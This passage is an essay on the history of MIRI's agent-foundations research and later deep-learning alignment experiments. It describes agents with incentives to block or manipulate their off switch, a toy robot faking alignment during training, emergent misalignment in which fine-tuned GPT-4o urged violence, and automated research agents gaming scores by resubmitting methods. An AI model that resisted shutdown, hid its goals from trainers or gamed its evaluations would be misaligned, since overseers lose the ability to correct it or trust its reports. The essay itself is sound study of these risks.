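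The 2013 draft did identify the next problem in this way, but progress on it was slow. That year, the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents that maximise expected utility (the average score of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) could trust their successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gave what they called basic results for such agents in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

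Demski and his co-authors say an agent trusts its future self if it does not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai invented. An agent that follows this theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

Their simplest theorem applies to an agent that chooses its entire policy at once and whose rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it and is equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They proved this in a few lines but found the result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self.

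In a more realistic version, the agent decides as it goes along. It knows what rule its future self will follow but not what actions the rule will produce, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. However, the theorem relies on strong assumptions. A self-modification may change only one response to one situation. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They conjecture that further work could produce more realistic theorems, though these would be "still woefully unrealistic".

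The Löbian obstacle was therefore mostly a problem for agents that rely on proof. Limited computing power is the harder problem for agents that use probabilities, and the 2025 paper offers mainly conjectures about it.

Löb's theorem is also useful in game theory, where self-reference can help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do best jointly if both cooperate, but each does better individually by defecting. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called DupocBot looks for a proof, up to a length set by a number k, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If two copies play each other, a short enough proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. The statement "both cooperate" is therefore true if it has such a proof, which is the condition Löb's theorem needs.

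In 2016 Andrew Critch, then a MIRI researcher, released a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies to programs that must eventually stop searching. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses it to show that two copies of DupocBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove its opponent will, cooperate whenever the limit on proof length is large enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have now checked this kind of cooperation by machine. The result is solid and may matter if AI agents begin to do business with one another. But it applies only to programs that search for proofs about each other, and some researchers consider programs that simulate their opponents more robust and prefer them.

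### An off switch that the agent accepts

An AI that reliably protects its goals is dangerous if its makers have given it the wrong ones. In 2015 Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky studied how to make an agent corrigible. In their simplified model, an agent takes one action, sees whether anyone has pressed its off switch, and then takes another. They looked for a utility function, or formula for scoring outcomes, that would make the agent shut down if someone had pressed the switch and otherwise do its normal job. The agent could not prevent people from pressing the switch or cause them to press it, and any machines it built had to obey the switch too.

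Simple scores for finishing a job and for shutting down don't make an agent neutral about whether people press its shutdown button. If the job is worth 100 points and shutting down is worth 0, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 150 points, it will press the button itself or try to get someone else to press it.

Armstrong's idea was to make the agent indifferent. Let N be its score for the normal job and S its score for shutting down. When someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus a correction θ, where

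θ = E[N | no press] − E[S | press].

E stands for the expected value, given the agent's first action. If p is the probability of a press, the agent's total expected score is

p × (E[S | press] + θ) + (1 − p) × E[N | no press] = E[N | no press].

The probability p has disappeared from the right-hand side, so the agent gains nothing just by making a press more or less likely.

But the agent still has a reason to interfere with its off switch, because it can gain by changing when the button is pressed. Suppose it runs a factory that makes 100 units in fine weather and 20 in a storm, and that the two are equally likely. If the press doesn't depend on the weather, the agent's expected score is 60. Now suppose the agent wires the button so that it is pressed only in storms. No press then means fine weather, so the agent's expected score rises to 100, even though the factory produces less than before.

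Researchers can remove this incentive by changing the formula to use what would happen if someone intervened to prevent the press. But the agent still has no reason to care what happens after a press, because θ makes up for anything it loses when someone presses the button. It will build a helper machine with no working off switch if that saves a little money.

Yudkowsky was referring to this formula in 2022 when he wrote that MIRI had tried and failed. The failure is instructive because the model gives designers advantages that engineers working on a real system would not have. The agent has only two moves, its designers can write any utility function they like, and it will follow that function exactly. Demski and colleagues now describe corrigibility as a problem of trust, in which the AI must be content to let humans act as they choose. They treat it as a future application of their theorems,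 which still yield no significant practical advice about it.

### Logical induction

The strongest result in MIRI's published work concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory lets you be unsure how a coin will land, but it assumes you have already worked out every logical consequence of what you know. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The rules of probability require you to be at least as sure of a consequence as of its premise, so a perfect reasoner would be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

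*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treated a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 30 per cent will buy or sell its share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one, gradually settling which shares pay out.

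A trader is an algorithm that decides each day what to buy and sell. It is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible winnings are unlimited, where "possible" means not ruled out by the proofs so far. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit them.

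Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" as n grows, although only about one in ten of these statements is true. A trader who sells one share in each statement collects 30 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, and keeps profiting for as long as the mistake continues. The criterion rules this out, so the price must approach 10 cents unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits.

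Many other guarantees follow from the same condition. In the limit, the reasoner's beliefs become logically consistent. If a program always produces outputs in a certain range, the reasoner learns this in good time, often long before it could run the program on the inputs in question. It also learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter paper on the criterion, adds that logical inductors come to place strong trust in their own reasoning, a probabilistic counterpart of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that works by proof.

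"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. The algorithm combines a growing collection of possible traders into a single firm, limits how much each trader can lose, and searches for prices at which the firm can't make a significant profit. This takes an enormous amount of computation. Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and has no way to select which questions to spend them on.

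Another difficulty besides speed is that the guarantees only describe the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor. Someone could replace a logical inductor's beliefs for the first million days with nonsense, and the whole sequence would still satisfy the criterion. But an engineer switching on an AI on a particular day needs to know how good its beliefs are on that day.

This also causes trouble when a logical inductor has to make decisions. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent would also need to assign probabilities to complete descriptions of its own future beliefs, which are far larger than any statement it has considered. Demski and Martín Soto found a way to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory in 2023, but Demski and colleagues concede in their 2025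 paper that the resulting version of updateless decision theory is "not a very good one".

### Agents inside the world

In 2018 Demski and Scott Garrabrant collected these problems under the name embedded agency. Textbook agents resemble someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only through the controls. A real AI is part of the world it is trying to change. It is smaller than that world, so it can't model all of it, and it or others can alter its parts.

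"Embedded Agency" divided the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about into decision theory, models of a world that contains the modeller, trust in successors and helpers, and the danger that part of an agent will pursue goals of its own. It described these problems without claiming to solve them. One example shows how basic some of them are. An agent that knows its own source code must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and it looks for proofs of what will happen under each choice. Suppose it proves the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". It then takes the five and gets $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The agent can therefore prove that the statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove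 the statement itself, so a simply designed agent takes the $5. Its reasoning contains no logical mistake, but the logic gives it no sensible way to evaluate the choice it won't make.

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, from 2020, describe an agent without assuming a fixed border between it and the world. A frame is a table whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the possible states of its environment. Each cell holds the world that results. If the rows are "carry an umbrella" and "leave it at home" and the columns are "rain" and "sun", the table has four cells. The same set of worlds can appear in many tables, depending on which part of the world you treat as the agent.

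With this table you can define exactly what an agent can control and what it can observe. An agent can control an event if one row guarantees it and another rules it out. It can observe an event if, for any two rows, another row amounts to "do the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't". Garrabrant proved that an agent can't both control and observe the same event. If it could do both with rain, it could adopt the plan "prevent rain if it rains, and cause rain if it doesn't", which is a contradiction. These definitions make the concept of an agent clearer, but they provide no method for learning the table or choosing good goals. A table of every way the world could go is also far too large to write down.

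Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, deals with the fact that an agent is smaller than its world. Ordinary Bayesian learning works best when one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right, and an embedded agent has no room for such a hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis be a whole set of probability distributions. For example, "every second digit is 0" says nothing about the other digits, so the set contains every distribution in which that pattern holds. The agent chooses the policy π with the best worst case over the set C:

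maximise over π the minimum over μ in C of E[U | π, μ],

where U is its utility. Under suitable conditions, the agent can learn to do nearly as well as its best incomplete hypothesis guarantees, even if it never understands the rest of its environment.

An agent can therefore have useful guarantees without a perfect model of the world, which removes one of the more unrealistic assumptions in earlier theories of ideal reasoning. But finding the worst case over a large set of possibilities generally takes too much computation, and someone still has to supply a utility function that is safe to maximise.

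### What outside reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's papers on such questions in 2016, with help from seven computer science professors, one graduate student and its own technical advisers. It concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the dangers of advanced AI compared with other technical work on the same problem. It called this conclusion "particularly tentative", because some advisers thought the research could be very valuable if done well. Some reviewers also found individual papers novel and impressive.

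Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave a more detailed assessment in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for MIRI's research. He agreed with MIRI that the existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to the first advanced AI systems. Even if the theory reached maturity and little other alignment research took place, he gave it about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI.

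Dewey knew of no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI, a famous description of this type, had inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. He also suspected that any practical approximation of MIRI's ideal reasoners would lose the properties that made them attractive.

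He then compared MIRI's research with its main rival, training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. MIRI's theory would add little if that approach worked, so he lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent. He wanted enough of MIRI's research to continue that people could find out whether he was wrong, but he was ambivalent about funding more.

Part of Dewey's case was that few AI researchers supported the work, but he recognised a weakness in this argument. MIRI's decision theory also had few supporters among professional philosophers, even though he believed it was a significant advance in philosophy. MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style, so the lack of support might partly reflect poor communication. His technical advisers' doubts were harder to explain this way, because he had talked to them at length and was fairly confident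 that they understood the research.

Soares replied in the discussion that MIRI did not expect an AGI to need flawless code or a proof of safety. He was worried about small early choices that cause serious problems later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security holes decades later. He also thought Dewey was asking too much of basic theory. Bayesian ideas help machine learning researchers choose and justify their methods even when no program follows them exactly, and he hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help in the same way.

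Neither could point to a decisive test. But Dewey's estimate assumed the theory would reach maturity, so it didn't include the risk that the work would take too long. Anyone who saw an even chance of finishing in time would have to halve his 10 per cent. Much of his remaining hope also depended on the possibility that advanced AI would be unlike the machine learning of 2017.

### Whether slow progress shows that the problem is infeasible

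A reader who objected to MIRI's pessimism in 2024 reasonably argued that if only ten to twenty people have ever tried an original approach to alignment, their failure is weak evidence that the problem is infeasible.

Logical induction supports the same reader's claim that conceptual progress can come suddenly. Philosophers and mathematicians had proposed separate requirements for reasoning about unproved mathematics since at least 1950. In 2016 a team of five found a single condition that implies many of them. A forecast made in 2015 from the previous sixty-five years of progress would have been too pessimistic.

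The reader's comparison with special relativity is less convincing. Physicists before Einstein had precise equations and experimental results that any new theory had to explain, but researchers in agent foundations often don't know what would count as success. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as a major obstacle in their subject, where researchers usually list properties that seem desirable and look for a theory that has them. More people would produce more attempts, but without a good test they might not agree on which ones worked.

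Some recent papers argue for a stronger conclusion, that no amount of effort could succeed. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers an AI supervisor that certifies another AI as safe and can modify itself. The paper claims that if these modifications can disrupt safety, no algorithm can always determine whether the supervisor's verdicts will still be correct after its next change. Adding a second supervisor to watch the first raises the same question about the second. People could check again after each change, but by then the new system would already be acting.

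Even if this argument is sound, it rules out only a method that works for every possible self-modifying system, not alignment itself. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs do. MIRI wanted to design one system carefully enough that people could prove things about it. Impossibility results like this one are a bigger problem for anyone who has to check a system they did not design.

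Researchers can also ask for less than a proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the Löbian obstacle among the formal barriers to self-improvement, and aims for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of exact self-verification. This avoids the obstacle but brings back the small risk at each step that MIRI had sought to remove through proof. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how many steps there are and whether people can correct a mistake.

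The published record gives little reason to think the problem is infeasible, and more reason to think it would have taken a long time. The tiling problem has been open since 2013, and the best results on it still need assumptions that their authors consider unrealistic. A sudden advance could have come at any time, but MIRI's plan needed several before a rival finished its AI.

In the 2013 discussion of tiling agents, the commenter who doubted Yudkowsky's choice of model suggested waiting until it was clearer what AGI would look like, then developing a theory for that type of AI. This would have left less time for the mathematics, but MIRI would not have had to guess years in advance what kind of system its theory would have to describe.

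## Experiments on trained systems: why deep learning did not fit the plan

In MIRI's models, such as the agent with an off switch, the designers write down the AI's goal as a formula. If the agent misbehaves, they can read the formula, find the incentive that causes the problem and try another formula. The AI systems that companies went on to build are neural networks, which MIRI's theory does not describe.

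Programmers who use deep learning also write a formula, but it does a different job. They begin with a network whose weights are random numbers, and with a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what they want. The training program runs examples through the network, calculates the loss, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight).

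Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function, but the loss function isn't part of the finished network. If the network ends up pursuing a goal, that goal is somewhere in billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Developers usually can't tell from these numbers what goal the network has, or whether it has one. Some people still object to calling these systems black boxes, because developers can read and edit every number.

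MIRI had wanted people to understand minds before building one. Deep learning lets a company build a capable system and study it afterwards, or not at all. Rivals could therefore proceed without a theory of intelligence, while a careful team still needed a theory of alignment. Much of that theory now had to describe a system that did not exist until someone had trained it.

### The argument about learned optimisers

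*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explained how a correct loss function might still produce an AI with the wrong goal. MIRI supported the work, and Scott Garrabrant was a co-author. The paper considered a network that has learned to search through possible plans for the ones that score best on some internal goal. It called such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", because the network is one level below the training process that produced it.

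Hubinger and colleagues' main analogy was human evolution. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes, yet people care about food, company and avoiding pain, and some decide not to have children. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce a mind whose goals differ from what it was selected for, though they did not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

On this view, alignment has two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a loss function that matches what people want. Inner alignment means getting the network to adopt the goal that the loss function specifies. MIRI's agent with an off switch had only the outer problem, because its goal was the formula its designers wrote.

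Suppose programmers reward an agent for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things will earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the second agent will skilfully go to the red objects instead.

Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect training to favour such substitute goals. They may be simpler to represent, and they can take less calculation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can avoid the injury without that reasoning.

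More varied training, such as mazes with blue doors, could teach the difference. But Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. In their toy example, a robot performs the same task five times. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training will replace its goal with the trainers' goal. A robot that goes to B immediately will therefore reach it only once, while one that goes to A twice will keep its goal and can reach B in the remaining three runs. If the robot understands this schedule, its best strategy is to go to A until training ends.

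This can happen only if the network has a goal that extends beyond the current training step, has learned what training selects for, and predicts that the threat of modification will end. Such a network represents what its trainers want as a fact about the world but hasn't adopted it as a goal. Trainers who look only at its behaviour can't distinguish it from a network that has adopted that goal.

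This was still a theoretical argument in 2019, with no demonstration. Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment hypothetical and said researchers understood very little about the conditions that produce learned optimisers.

### Game-playing agents with the wrong goal

The first experiments tested a simpler part of the argument, that an agent can remain competent while pursuing something its trainers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging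 the obstacles.

Other agents, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. They also trained agents in a game where keys were scarce and only opening chests was rewarded. When keys became plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed their reward.

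An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may have arisen because the trained agent was better at staying alive.

The failure was easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. When DeepMind researchers repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), they varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere.

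However, these researchers already knew that the coin's position was the misleading clue, whereas someone who trains a general-purpose system has to guess which of the many coincidences in the training data will matter later. The experiments are also limited evidence for learned optimisers because they measured only behaviour. An agent that had only a habit of moving right would look much the same as one that planned to reach the right-hand wall.

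### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger result with GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models. They fine-tuned the model, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 requests for computer code paired with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards it sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

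According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear when Betley's team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the change. It seems to have mattered that the training answers were ones a careless or malicious assistant would give.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. The original study found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team had picked those questions after the fact for their interesting answers. On 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

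In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect without code, by training models on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when they trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by giving it higher scores for wrong answers. A score contains too little information to teach a model how a malicious character talks, so they suggested that training might be drawing on something already in the model.

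To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's internal activity into features. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them. Strengthening one feature, which they named "toxic persona", made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned. Weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour in the fine-tuned models. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

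In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of similar features in four other models. They searched a million web documents of the kind that developers use for training, and the closest matches included recurring stories about villains and domination. Developers had not designed these models to act like villains, but the training text contained many villains, and narrow fine-tuning could bring out that behavior.

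It is less clear how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment and evaluated more than a million responses. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The effect usually appeared late in training, after the models had learned 93 per cent of the task on average, so developers could often avoid it by stopping early. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two others with well over 200 billion weights.

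If larger models are more vulnerable, the problem could get worse as AI improves. The most recent comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026), found no such pattern. It fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The highest average was 0.565, for a model with 14 billion weights, and the lowest was 0.001, for one with 27 billion. Both extremes are hard to interpret, because the first model also lost some of its general ability and the second has an unusual architecture that the fine-tuning may have barely affected. The largest model had 70 billion weights, so the study did not cover the range in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect.

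The standard way of counting misaligned answers also has a problem. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on two sets of harmless preferences, one artistic and the other crude and toilet-related. The usual scoring method still classed 5.88 and 4.52 per cent of the coherent answers as misaligned, about the same rate as another team had found after training on malicious code. Either harmless training can misalign a model, as the paper concludes, or the method also counts answers that are merely odd. A rate of a few per cent therefore means little without a careful comparison.

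Developers can undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove the misbehaviour from a model trained on insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that some misbehaviour can survive and be missed by standard tests. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no bad answers on the standard test. When they added instructions that resembled its earlier coding work, it misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions. This supports Hubinger's warning that good behaviour under test proves little, although a habit tied to a particular context is a simpler explanation than deliberate deception.

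In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately trained the model on bad examples. A company could cause similar damage by accident through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking in its production training could lead to broader misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect outside a company's production training. Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned.

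### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

The researcher Paul Christiano had written several papers on agent foundations, but he thought people should try to align neural networks as they were. He called an AGI "prosaic" if developers could build it without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and called the work of aligning such a system "prosaic alignment".

According to *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research, he was arguing against two groups. One thought nobody could do useful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. The other thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. The history suggests that MIRI used this second claim to justify trying to build its own AGI on different principles.

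If Christiano was right, researchers did not have to finish the theory before building began. They could test their methods on existing networks and improve those methods as the networks became more capable. This approach fitted his expectation that AI would advance gradually, since a sudden jump to superintelligence would leave little time to apply what people had learned from weaker systems.

His best-known proposal, iterated amplification, starts from the idea that an AI that imitates a person should be fairly safe. Many such imitators working together might be far more capable than one person and still be safe. Yudkowsky objected that this hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the imitators, because their combined work might serve a goal that nobody has checked, even if each one is harmless. MIRI also had the more general doubts behind its 2017 programme and *AGI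 Ruin*. It thought that networks are too opaque to inspect and that good behaviour in a weak system may not last as the system becomes stronger.

Christiano was largely right about how AI would develop. Companies have come much closer to AGI by scaling up existing methods, without needing a new theory of intelligence. But this doesn't show that people can align the resulting systems. Much of the work that followed was on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The technique also helped make ChatGPT popular, so its contribution to safety is hard to separate from its contribution to capabilities.

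*What just happened?* suggests that both sides overlooked another option, which was to use a theory of intelligence to align a network that someone else had built without such a theory. Soares had allowed for something similar in his 2018 footnote about descendants of deep learning.

### Knowing human values and having them

Language models also learned to understand human values, which many people had expected to be hard. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever do this, according to Transformer's 2026 news article *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Many prominent systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulations. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which could teach it nothing about what people care about. Language models pick up a great deal about human values because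 they learn from human writing.

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should have made MIRI more optimistic. MIRI had considered it both hard and important to specify human values in a form a machine could use. Yudkowsky had illustrated the difficulty with a genie that, when asked to get your mother away from a building, throws her out of it. A modern language model can recognize that this isn't what you meant.

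Barnett argued that a usable understanding of people had arrived long before superintelligence, while humans could still examine it and build on it. He did not claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, since MIRI had always assumed it would understand them perfectly well.

Yudkowsky replied that predicting what people say about morality is different from being motivated by it. A con man, for example, may understand his victim's wishes very well. Yudkowsky also thought the most useful goals for a first powerful AI, such as corrigibility and having little impact on the world, weren't ordinary human values and so weren't in the training text. A critic answered that people write about these ideas often enough for a model to learn them. The critic also thought developers could use a model's knowledge to define an AI's goals, at least approximately, though it was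 still unclear how reliable that knowledge would be in unfamiliar situations.

Yudkowsky saw some good news in language models, because an AI that thinks in English might be easier to read. But he thought the opacity of deep learning far outweighed this. One of his MIRI colleagues added that the main problem had always been how to aim a superintelligence at any specific goal at all, and that choosing the right goal was a further, smaller problem.

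Part of this dispute is about what MIRI's old writings meant. Barnett's reading is understandable, since the genie in the story fails by carrying out a badly specified wish. But emergent misalignment supports MIRI's view that knowing human values is not enough to produce good behaviour. GPT-4o had learned about human values, and also about villains, from an enormous amount of text, yet training it on 6,000 pieces of bad code was enough to make it recommend violence.

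The same experiments partly support Barnett. If a model is easy to turn into a villain because it knows about villains, then knowing about decent people should make decent behaviour easier to train, and Wang's results with 200 harmless examples suggest that it does. A language model's judgement would have been even more useful to MIRI's original designers, who planned to write a goal into a system they understood and could have used the model to help write it. Deep learning produced a usable description of human values, but it did not provide a reliable way to make that description a network's goal.

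### The evidence in 2026

Some researchers have become much less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. The following month David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even without further progress on alignment.

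Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that models now understand human values fairly well from the start. He also rejects a central assumption of the build-first strategy, that a single model would gain a decisive advantage. He doesn't expect this because AI has improved smoothly and new models are very expensive, so he thinks developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes.

Others accept much of this evidence but draw a more cautious conclusion. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger, now also at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expect the main difficulty to come when people have to oversee systems smarter than themselves. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming more aligned as they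 become more capable, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reports that language models have made its author more hopeful too, but guesses that the work is only 10 to 20 per cent done and will very likely not be finished in time.

AI might speed up the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small language models. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had not seen.

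The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems that the humans worked on. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. That version scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

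Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. A larger limitation is that the experiment covered only failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research is vague and hard to check. Even without trying to deceive anyone, AIs doing this research could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers could become confident in an unsafe system. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on developers catching serious failures in time to correct them, and they could miss errors of this kind.

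## Data on money and compute: why small teams fell behind

The build-first strategy assumed that insight would matter more than money. In late 2008 Yudkowsky defended that assumption in an exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who disputed it. MIRI later published the exchange, along with a live debate from 2011, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that no one else can keep up.

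### Deep insights or accumulated resources

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on a mind's basic design, and that the design depended mostly on deep insights. He guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, though he said he had no real numbers to support this. In his view, evolution had put the brain together haphazardly. Neurons also fire only about a hundred times a second, while a computer chip of the time ran at two billion cycles a second. If he was right, a small team with the right ideas already had enough hardware.

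Hanson expected future AIs to get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources" and only slightly from new architecture. He inferred from research on innovation that most of its value comes from many small improvements. He also thought that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation.

One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone what computers could do, and he planned to use his tools to build better tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

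A team can pull far ahead if progress depends on one big idea that it alone has. If progress depends on sixty small ideas, one team may have thirty that its rival lacks, but the rival has another thirty, and both sets gradually spread. Hanson accepted that one big idea could put a team far ahead but thought it unlikely.

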